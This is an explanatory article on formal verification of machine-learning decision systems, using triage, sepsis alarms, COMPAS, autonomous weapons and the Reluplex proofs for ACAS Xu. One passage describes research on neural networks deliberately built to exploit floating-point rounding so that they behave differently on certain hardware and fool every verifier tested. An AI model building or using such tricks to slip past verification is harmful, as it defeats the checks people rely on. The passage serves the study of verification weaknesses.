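# Formal verification of AI-based decision systems and the call for randomized and quantitative formal methods

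## Formal verification and systems that learn

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or an algorithm that searches for a proof, to check whether a model of a system meets a precisely stated property. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) proposes extending it to artificial intelligence. The paper uses the name "Verified AI" for the goal of building AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness. It lists five challenges to reaching that goal and calls for "randomized and quantitative formal methods" to address one of them.

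An AI-based decision system is a computer system that uses a model fitted to data to make or inform decisions. Suppose an emergency department uses a program that reads a new patient's age, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen and returns a score from 0 to 100. Patients who score above 70 go to the front of the queue. A training algorithm, not a programmer, produced the scoring rule by fitting it to the records of past patients. Hospitals are already testing models of this sort. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* reports a study at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York in September and October 2024, in which a model and the triage nurses each predicted which arriving patients would need a bed.

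### Three inputs and an answer

A verification tool needs three inputs, which Seshia and colleagues write as S, Φ and E. S is a model of the system. Φ is the property the system should satisfy, also called the specification. E is a model of the environment, which formally describes the inputs and surroundings under which the property should hold. The tool returns yes if S satisfies Φ in E, and some tools add a proof. Otherwise it returns no, usually with a counterexample, which is a concrete case where the system violates the property.

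In the emergency department, S is the scoring function. E might be every combination of an age between 0 and 110, a pulse between 20 and 250, and so on. Φ might require that when two patients differ only in blood oxygen, the one with less oxygen never gets the lower score. A counterexample would be two otherwise identical patients, one at 86 percent oxygen with a score of 64 and one at 93 percent with a score of 71, because the sicker patient would have to wait behind the other.

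Formal verification always shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the system's behavior satisfies certain requirements (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*). A correct proof is therefore compatible with bad outcomes, because the assumptions may be false or the requirement may be the wrong one. The paper gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can meet this requirement by endlessly dumping its container and cleaning up the same dirt.

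In testing, by contrast, the tester runs the model on a sample of cases with known outcomes and computes a score. For triage models the usual score is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome (such as death or intensive care) above a random patient who did not; guessing gives 0.5. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review of 14 studies, found values from 0.642 to 0.991 and suggests that the highest may come from overfitting or leaked data. Even without such problems, the score is only an average over the sample. Testing can reveal failures, but it cannot rule them out unless it covers every possible input.

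*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) gives an example from outside medicine. The models use groundwater depth, slope, strength of shaking, and distance to the nearest free face (an open edge such as a river bank) to predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. One model, trained on data from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, reached an accuracy of 82.5 percent but violated all four properties that Kumar specified. One property was that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. Another was that the model must not predict sliding at a site more than 2.5 kilometers from a free face under weak shaking. Only 4 sites in the training data met those conditions, and none of them had slid, so a test on similar records would have included almost no sites where this second violation could appear.

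### How a solver finds a counterexample

A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". A satisfying assignment is a choice of true or false for each variable that makes the whole formula true.

Take a toy version of the triage program with three variables: L for low oxygen, P for a racing pulse and U for "urgent". The program marks a patient urgent exactly when both signs are present. The property demands that it mark the patient urgent when at least one is present. To look for a violation, one joins the description of the system to the negation of the property:

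(U if and only if (L and P)) and (L or P) and (not U)

Two of the eight possible assignments satisfy this formula, and both are counterexamples: low oxygen alone and a racing pulse alone, each without the urgent mark. If none did, the formula would be unsatisfiable, which would prove the property. Computing the number of assignments that satisfy a formula is called model counting.

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a Boolean formula has a satisfying assignment. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments, too many to list when n is large. The solver instead assigns a value to one variable, works out which values this forces on others, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. The problem is NP-complete, and no one knows a method that is fast on every formula. In practice, solvers do far better than this worst case suggests. In 2011, de Moura and Bjørner reported in *Satisfiability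 Modulo Theories* that solvers could handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

Pulse rates and scores, however, are numbers. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also accepts formulas that contain arithmetic. De Moura and Bjørner show how a SAT solver and an arithmetic solver divide the work on the formula "x is not at least 3, and x is at least 3 or at least 5." The SAT solver first treats the two comparisons as true-or-false variables, and assigns false to "at least 3" and true to "at least 5." The arithmetic solver rejects this, since any number that is at least 5 is also at least 3, and adds that fact to the formula. The SAT solver runs again and finds no assignment that works, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

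Kumar used an SMT solver to check the earthquake models. Each model is a sum of many decision trees that only compare inputs with fixed thresholds, so it divides the input space into finitely many boxes and gives a constant output in each. The solver can therefore decide questions about the model exactly. When Kumar forced one model's predicted risk to rise with the shaking, the solver proved the shaking property but still found violations of other properties, and accuracy dropped to 69.3 percent. None of the 33 variants satisfied all four properties with an accuracy above 80 percent.

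### Soundness and completeness

A verifier may also fail to reach a verdict. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) allows three outputs: true, false and unknown. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true". It is complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. As Szász and colleagues note, a program that searches for failures and returns "true" when it finds none is complete, because it will find none in a system that has none. Ordinary testing is a verifier of this second kind if one treats a passed test as proof, and it is unsound.

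Many tools for neural networks are sound but incomplete. They pass a whole range of inputs through the network and compute a range that certainly contains every output. Suppose the actual scores for a group of patients lie between 45 and 68, and the tool computes a range from 40 to 75. The property "nobody in this group scores above 70" is true, but the tool has to return "unknown" because the computed range extends above 70. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explanations for neural networks, attributes this "don't know" state to bounds that are too loose. Exact methods avoid it but have to solve an NP-complete problem, and Szász and colleagues add that the solvers they use may contain shortcuts that break soundness.

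Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. When a verifier wrongly reports that a property holds, the error is hard to catch, because on difficult problems nobody knows the right answer. The benchmark SoundnessBench, part of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), avoids this problem by using synthetic problems that all contain a counterexample, some of them made hard for standard search methods to find. Any tool that claims a proof on one of these problems probably has a bug.

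### What learning does to the three inputs

The designer of a device driver knows how its environment can interact with it, but a hospital knows its future patients only through records of past ones, which may be few. *Artificial intelligence-driven triage in emergency departments* (Akan, Kucuk and colleagues, 2026) compared eight triage models on the records of 510 patients, whereas the six Mount Sinai departments see about 500,000 people a year. The environment model E can allow every combination of values within plausible ranges, but that includes patients who cannot exist, such as one with a normal pulse and almost no blood pressure, and a counterexample involving such a patient is a false alarm. Seshia and colleagues warn that for systems in complex surroundings, such as a car in city traffic, models this permissive produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless.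 The alternative is to estimate from data how likely each kind of patient is, but any gaps in the data then carry over to the proof.

The natural specification for a triage model is that sick patients go first, but "sick" has no definition in logic. Experts also disagree about individual cases. *Predicting triage of pediatric patients in the emergency department* cites a study of 500 patients in which all evaluators assigned the same triage category to only 23.8 percent of patients. The evaluators seem to have included AI models as well as nurses and doctors.

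One could replace the word with an official definition. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) examines what happens when developers do this for the training labels of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the measurements in the definition are also among the model's inputs, the model learns to recompute the definition. It then performs perfectly on test data built the same way but fails badly on real patients for whom some of those measurements are missing. A proof that the model matches the definition would not have exposed this failure.

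Partial properties can still be worth having. For example, a patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five. In *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023), Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues trained separate models for each horizon from one to ten years on data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and counted how often the predictions broke this rule. With logistic regression and random forests, about 20 percent of patients had at least one violation. With neural networks and XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, over 99 percent did. They think the direct harm from this error is probably limited, but standard training did not ensure that the predictions followed even a simple, undisputed rule.

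Older clinical software consists of rules that people wrote and can read. In *Model Checking Clinical Decision Support Systems Using SMT*, Hekmatnejad, Simms and Fainekos (2019) translated seven publicly available sets of such rules into SMT formulas. In one set, the solver found a condition that no patient can meet because it required an age of both at most 18 and at least 50. The solver also identified the faulty condition, which an editor can fix.

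A learned scoring function has no such line to correct. It is a long list of fitted numbers that mean nothing individually. The list changes whenever the hospital retrains the model on new patients, so an old proof no longer applies. Size is another obstacle. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025, still lists scaling to large and complex models among the main gaps.

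A subtler difficulty is that proofs about neural networks usually treat the fitted numbers as exact real numbers, whereas computers round. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behavior on particular hardware or software. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. These deliberate attacks show that the S in a proof is not the same object as the program on the hospital's computer, but they do not establish how often rounding matters by accident.

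### Guarantees with an error and a confidence

When a proof is infeasible, one can estimate how often the system fails by testing it on randomly drawn inputs. The standard guarantee for such an estimate, called an (ε, δ) guarantee, is that it lies within ε of the true failure rate with probability at least 1 − δ.

Say a failure is a patient whom the model leaves in the ordinary queue and who needs intensive care within the hour. Let p be the true share of such patients among all arrivals. The tester draws n patients independently from the population that E describes, and divides the number of failures by n. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, bounds the chance that this estimate is off by more than ε:

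chance of a larger error ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 18,445 patients. If 369 of them are failures, the estimate is 2 percent and the interval for p runs from 1 to 3 percent. The procedure has at most a 5 percent chance of producing an interval that misses p. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 roughly doubles the sample, to 38,005. With δ still at 0.05, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the sample by a hundred, to more than 1.8 million.

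The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or inner workings, which is much of its appeal for systems that learn. But it applies only to one fixed model, whereas (ε, δ) bounds for learning algorithms concern what a model will be like after training. Russell and colleagues are skeptical of those bounds because most cover unrealistically simple settings and, even there, need prohibitively large samples.

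Readers often confuse the two percentages in this example. The 2 percent is the estimated share of arriving patients who are harmed by the model's errors. The 5 percent means that if many hospitals ran the same test on fresh samples, at most about one in twenty would get an estimate that is off by more than a percentage point. A hospital can make the 5 percent as small as it likes by testing the model on more patients, but this doesn't change how often the model harms them. Reducing that harm requires a different model or a different way of using it.

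The failure rate and the confidence level are easiest to confuse when a test finds no failures. Suppose a model is tested on 300 random patients and fails on none of them. A model that fails on 1 percent of patients would pass this test with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. The tester can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 percent. "The model is 95 percent safe" would be a wrong summary of that result, and so would "the model is safe with 95 percent confidence", which leaves out the failure rate.

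A "true" from a sound verifier involves neither number, because the procedure has no chance of error, apart from bugs, and the system has no failures anywhere in E. But both kinds of result depend on E. If a flu epidemic changes who comes in, p may change, and δ does not account for that.

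## Why proof is asked for in medicine, aviation, sentencing and war

Automated systems increasingly take part in medical, aeronautical, sentencing and military decisions. Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (2020), in *On Testing of Samplers*, write that the possible long-term impact of these decisions has led to research on correct-by-construction design, which means building a system by steps that ensure its specification instead of checking it afterwards. They also cite the call by Seshia and colleagues for randomized and quantitative formal methods. Their introduction covers all this in a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

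1. AI systems already influence decisions in these four fields.
2. Their errors can do grave harm that nobody can undo.
3. Tests on past data cannot show that such errors are rare enough.
4. Developers should therefore design correctness in and prove it.

Meel and colleagues support the first two steps with one citation per field: an article on health policy, a chapter on how people work with automated decision aids, a law article on machine learning in sentencing, and an article on autonomous weapons and strategic stability. None of these is about verification, so the last two steps need other support.

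### From testing to proof

*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) argues for proof on the usual ground that tests rarely cover every input. It also gives examples of failures in learned systems that an ordinary test set would probably miss. Graffiti on a stop sign can keep an image classifier from recognizing it, and a little added noise can make a classifier label a harmless skin lesion malignant.

Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, answers the worry that proof will never work on AI systems by pointing to the history of ordinary software. In 1979 three prominent computer scientists predicted that program verification was "bound to fail", but formal methods are now recommended in certification processes for aeronautics, rail and nuclear power. Terrier thinks AI is at a similar early stage, but he distinguishes between learned systems with a mathematical specification and those without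 one. Without a specification, a proof can show that the output stays the same under small disturbances, such as a change in brightness, but not that the output was right.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, are more pessimistic. They hold that existing methods do not achieve provable guarantees for systems with learned components, because the components lack specifications and the networks are too large to analyze. Engineers of conventional safety-critical software can at least aim for a program without faults, whereas failures of learned models are "too easy to find". If they are right, the weakness of testing does not by itself make proof available. They recommend statistical guarantees instead, about a quantity that one can write as

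failure rate = sum over all inputs x of O(x) · [1 if N(x) ≠ f(x), otherwise 0]

Here N(x) is the model's answer, f(x) is the right answer, and O(x) is the probability that x comes up in use. Bounding this number, by proof or by sampling, requires knowing what counts as the right answer and which inputs will occur. The four fields differ greatly in how much is known about these two things.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

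Sepsis leads to an estimated 1.7 million adult hospitalizations a year in the United States, and each hour treatment is delayed is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a program that computes a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold, the program alerts the staff, who decide what to do. More than half of US hospitals use the program, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

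Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic's documents gave one between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67 percent. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, only 843 of which involved sepsis, so there were about seven false alarms for each correct one. In only 183 of those 843 had the staff not given antibiotics in time.

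Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. In the formula above, this is a disagreement about f. A proof that the failure rate was low under one definition might not have held under the other.

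The results also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model in which its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version uses decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It reached AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 and beat the first version at every site. But false alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged encounters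 involved sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbor's setting could get very different results. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

The sepsis alarm clearly supports the claim that AI systems already influence grave decisions, but it is weaker evidence that tests on past data are inadequate. An ordinary test on past records showed that the first version failed often. The problem was that hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before anyone had adequately evaluated it.

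Testing can also overstate a model's accuracy when the model's alerts influence the diagnoses it is scored against. In the 2026 study, a patient could count as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. But their count leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated, and the study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

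A verification tool could check some properties of the alarm. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. "No alert appears in the first hour without a blood count" is a precise requirement, and a programmer could prove that the software meets it. Another requirement, if doctors agreed on it, could be that a higher heart rate never lowers the score. The new version consists of decision trees, like the earthquake models that Kumar checked, so anyone to whom Epic gave the model could in principle use a similar solver to check whether it meets this requirement.

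Neither property guarantees that the alarm catches sepsis in time. At the University of Michigan, 30 percent of encounters with sepsis met the criteria within the first hour and without a blood count. Software proven to obey the first-hour rule would give no warning for these patients.

### What US regulators ask of medical AI

A 2016 US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance issued by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must work with ordinary medical information and must not analyze medical images or signals. It must also support a health professional's judgment without replacing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

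FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a slide presentation from March, lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional as a device, because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which grows when they have little time to consider anything else. Urgency also affects how the agency treats software for heart disease. It does not intend to enforce device rules for a certain program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to oversee the same program if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

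FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the agency's revised guidance on clinical decision support software as a cut in unnecessary regulation. The law firm Covington finds in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental change.

None of this requires proof. For exempt software, FDA recommends a plain-language account of the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation studies. Devices usually reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI-enabled devices on an earlier FDA list, 96 percent of them cleared this way. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved,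 AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the list had grown to 1,614 devices by September 2026 and that none of them used generative AI.

### Aircraft and very rare failures

The case against relying on tests alone is much stronger in aviation than in medicine. An aircraft control that failed on one flight in a thousand would be unusable, though missing only one case in a thousand would be excellent for a sepsis model. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no manufacturer can fly a new design long enough to measure such a rate.

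Engineers can also write down more of what they want, such as that two aircraft must stay a certain distance apart or that a plane must not descend below a certain altitude. Terrier's example of a learned application with a mathematical specification is ACAS Xu, an anti-collision system for aircraft. He thinks it can be verified in theory, but notes that the number of combinations to check is a serious obstacle. He also reports that formal analysis of a learned system for handling ruptured anchor lines on offshore drilling platforms established the conditions under which the system meets its specification.

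Aviation lacks a long record of learned systems making decisions in ordinary service. The best-known examples come from experiments. According to DARPA, the US defense research agency, machine-learning agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were on board and could take over. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, which suggests that engineers would often have to redo a proof during development.

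Civil aviation regulators are still writing their rules for AI components. The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. For now, the argument for proof in aviation concerns systems that manufacturers want to introduce more than systems already making decisions.

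Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, illustrate a limit of formal proof. Both involved MCAS, a flight-control function with no learned parts, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched up too steeply. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, MCAS responded largely as its designers had specified, and the pilots could not recover. A proof that the software met its specification could well have succeeded. Engineers might have found the danger through verification, but only if someone had thought to include sensor failure in the model of the environment.

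For aeronautics, Meel and colleagues cite a chapter by Mosier and Skitka on how human decision makers use automated aids. Mosier and Skitka's research helped establish the idea of automation bias, which the FDA now applies to sepsis alarms. A proof about the software alone does not cover a pilot who follows its wrong advice or stops looking for problems it does not report.

### COMPAS and State v. Loomis

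In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending from their criminal record and answers to questions. COMPAS rated Loomis as high risk. The judge mentioned the scores among his reasons and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

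Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS scores in his sentencing violated his right to due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS treated its workings as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the scores were accurate. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

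The Wisconsin court also required every presentence report that contains COMPAS scores to include a written warning to judges. The warning must state that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority defendants, and that its developers had not designed it for sentencing. The court did not require a validation study, let alone a proof, before judges could use the scores.

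Wing's example of racial bias in court software comes from a ProPublica investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, also published in 2016. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high risk score to 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants. The company that makes COMPAS replied that the scores were fair, using a definition of fairness incompatible with ProPublica's.

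One easily stated property is that two defendants who differ only in race must get the same score. COMPAS satisfies it trivially because race is not one of its inputs. Proving this would not change ProPublica's percentages, since other inputs, such as prior arrests, can differ between racial groups.

f is harder to specify in sentencing than in medicine. Doctors disagree about when sepsis begins, but they agree that the patient has some condition that the model should detect. For a risk score, the closest thing to a right answer is whether the person later offends, but the records include only arrests or convictions, and they can't show what an imprisoned person would have done if released. Even a perfect forecast would not determine a sentence, because judges also consider the seriousness of the crime and what punishment the offender deserves.

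A simpler program would not remove this problem. Dressel and Farid reported in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) that a formula with only two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, predicted about as well as COMPAS, which was right about 65 percent of the time. Anyone can check such a formula by hand, but the check does not settle how much a court should rely on a forecast with that accuracy.

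Legislators can restrict these tools without any technical test. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

### Weapons that select targets

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exempt systems include supervised defenses against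 incoming missiles. In the 2025 defense authorization act, Congress required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The directive also requires rigorous "verification and validation". Engineers use this phrase for a wide range of tests and reviews, so a weapon can meet the requirement without formal proof. But at least one of its requirements resembles a formal specification. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. If a commander gives the limits as coordinates and a duration, a tool could check a model of the weapon's control software against them. The phrase "appropriate" human judgment can't be translated in a similar way into limits that a tool could check.

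A 2003 incident shows where formal analysis could help. During the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The classification criteria were broad because they had to cover many missiles from around the world, and the plane's identification signal did not get through. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, so although a person officially made the decision, there was little time to question the wrong classification behind it.

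Patriot's classification rules were not learned. A solver could have checked whether they would classify any friendly aircraft on a plausible flight path as a missile, provided the environment model included aircraft with failed identification equipment. If it had found such a case, the developers could have narrowed the rules or changed the procedures before the war.

In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used a more recent system, Lavender, in Gaza to mark as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said that the military approved its broad use after a check of several hundred randomly chosen cases found it right about 90 percent of the time, and that some officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and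 described its software as a tool that helps analysts.

If the officers' account is accurate, the military had a statistical estimate of the error rate. An error rate of 10 percent among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked. The objection to the practice is that no army should accept such a rate, or treat a program's mark as sufficient grounds to kill someone. A larger sample would have made the estimate more precise but would not have answered that objection. The law of war also requires that expected harm to civilians not be excessive relative to the military advantage. Commanders have to judge this case by case, and there is no known function that computes the right answer.

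The presence of an enemy is another obstacle to proof. Altmann and Sauer, whose article Meel and colleagues cite on military uses, worry that the autonomous weapons of two opposing sides could interact in ways neither side foresaw and escalate a crisis faster than people can step in. A proof about one side's weapons would need a model of the enemy's weapons, which the enemy keeps secret.

### Disputes about what is right

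Critics can therefore say that proof does not address the main objections to AI in sentencing and war. People who object to COMPAS or to autonomous weapons mostly claim that a forecast about a group should not lengthen one person's sentence, or that a machine should not choose whom to kill. Their complaint is usually not that the software deviates from its specification. Wing concedes part of this point. She expects that some desirable properties, such as ethical use, may be impossible to formalize, and that verification will be limited to what people can formalize.

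A stated property at least makes a claim open to checking, and *Loomis* is a good example. Loomis objected that COMPAS took his gender into account. Both sides agreed that it did, but Loomis said the program treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it used gender only to compare him with the right reference group. The court decided the issue without settling which description was correct. Someone with access to the program could have computed how the score changed when only the gender changed, and a verifier could have done so for every possible defendant. Whether a court may use gender at all would still have been a legal and moral question, but the judges would have known how the program used it.

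This reply depends on access to the system as much as on proof. COMPAS was a trade secret, Epic's sepsis model is proprietary, and armies classify their targeting systems. A company could publish a proof that outsiders can check without seeing the whole system, but the outsiders would still have to trust that the proof is about the program in use. In many of these cases, letting independent experts run the program on inputs they choose would answer much of what people want to know.

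The reply also works best for narrow properties, which may explain why Meel and colleagues test one component, the sampler, rather than try to verify a sentencing tool or a weapon. A sampler should draw each item with a stated probability, and people who disagree completely about prison sentences can agree on whether it does. Meel and colleagues note that their test gives only probabilistic guarantees, and that anyone who uses such methods in a safety-critical field has to plan for the cases in which they fail.

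## Yes-or-no proofs and the call for randomized and quantitative methods

ACAS Xu, which Terrier thinks engineers could verify in theory, is a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of a prototype of it made of neural networks. The networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier tools had verified.

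An older version of ACAS Xu is a table that assigns advice to each combination of sensor readings. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether it would fit in the memory of certified aircraft hardware. So the developers trained 45 small networks to imitate it, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network accepts any distance, angle or speed, so it could still give wrong advice for values between those tested.

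Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle θ at which the intruder appears, the intruder's relative heading ψ, and the two speeds, v_own and v_int. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks the drone uses. The network scores five options: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

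Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties. The first is that if the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. With d, a, b and c as the thresholds, it reads:

if ρ ≥ d, v_own ≥ a and v_int ≤ b, then y_COC ≤ c

Here y_COC is the network's score for "clear of conflict". As in the toy triage example, the solver works with the negation of the property and searches for inputs that meet the three conditions but give y_COC > c.

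### Splitting cases

Each hidden unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies the function max(0, x), known as a ReLU. The unit is active if the sum is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive if the sum is negative and becomes 0. If the state of every unit were known, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, could check the property quickly. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 of these units, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of states.

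Katz and colleagues explain their method on a network with one input and two hidden units:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose x lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and we want to prove that y stays below 0.5. A tool that only computes ranges finds that each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.4, so the sum lies between 0 and 0.8, and it returns "unknown". Splitting on whether the first unit is active gives a proof, because each case also fixes the state of the second unit. If the first unit is active, x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0, and y equals x, which is at most 0.4. If the first unit is inactive, x is at most 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 0.4.

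Reluplex avoids even these splits when it can. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation. Suppose the task is to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and raises y to 0.5. It then raises the first unit's output to 0.5 to make the sum correct, raises that unit's input to match, and sets x to 0.5. The second unit now has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, as the ReLU requires, so the search ends without a split.

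Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. In the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting on about 10 percent of the units often settled all the others, because narrowing the range of one value narrows the ranges of the values that depend on it. General-purpose solvers did not treat ReLUs this way. On eight simple questions with a limit of four hours each, two well-known SMT solvers answered none and the commercial optimizer Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

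### Why no known method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, even for properties that consist only of linear conditions on inputs and outputs. One half of the proof is easy: anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. The other half translates Boolean formulas into networks. Take the condition "L or P or U", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can compute whether it holds:

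1 − max(0, 1 − (L + P + U))

This equals 1 if at least one of the variables is 1, and 0 if none is. The network computes "not L" as 1 − L. For a formula that joins n such conditions with "and", the network adds up the n results, so its output is the number of conditions satisfied. The formula has a satisfying assignment if and only if the output can reach n. Further units force the inputs, which could otherwise be any numbers between 0 and 1, to lie very close to 0 or 1.

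A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every Boolean formula, and nobody knows how to build one. As with SAT solvers, this concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a particular network is hard to verify.

### Ten properties and 45 networks

Some of the ten properties applied to many networks and others to only one, for a total of 171 combinations of property and network. Katz and colleagues report 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. The first property held for 41 networks, and the checks on the other four timed out. Those 41 proofs took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits. Two other properties require that a network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead under specified conditions, and both held for all 42 networks tested.

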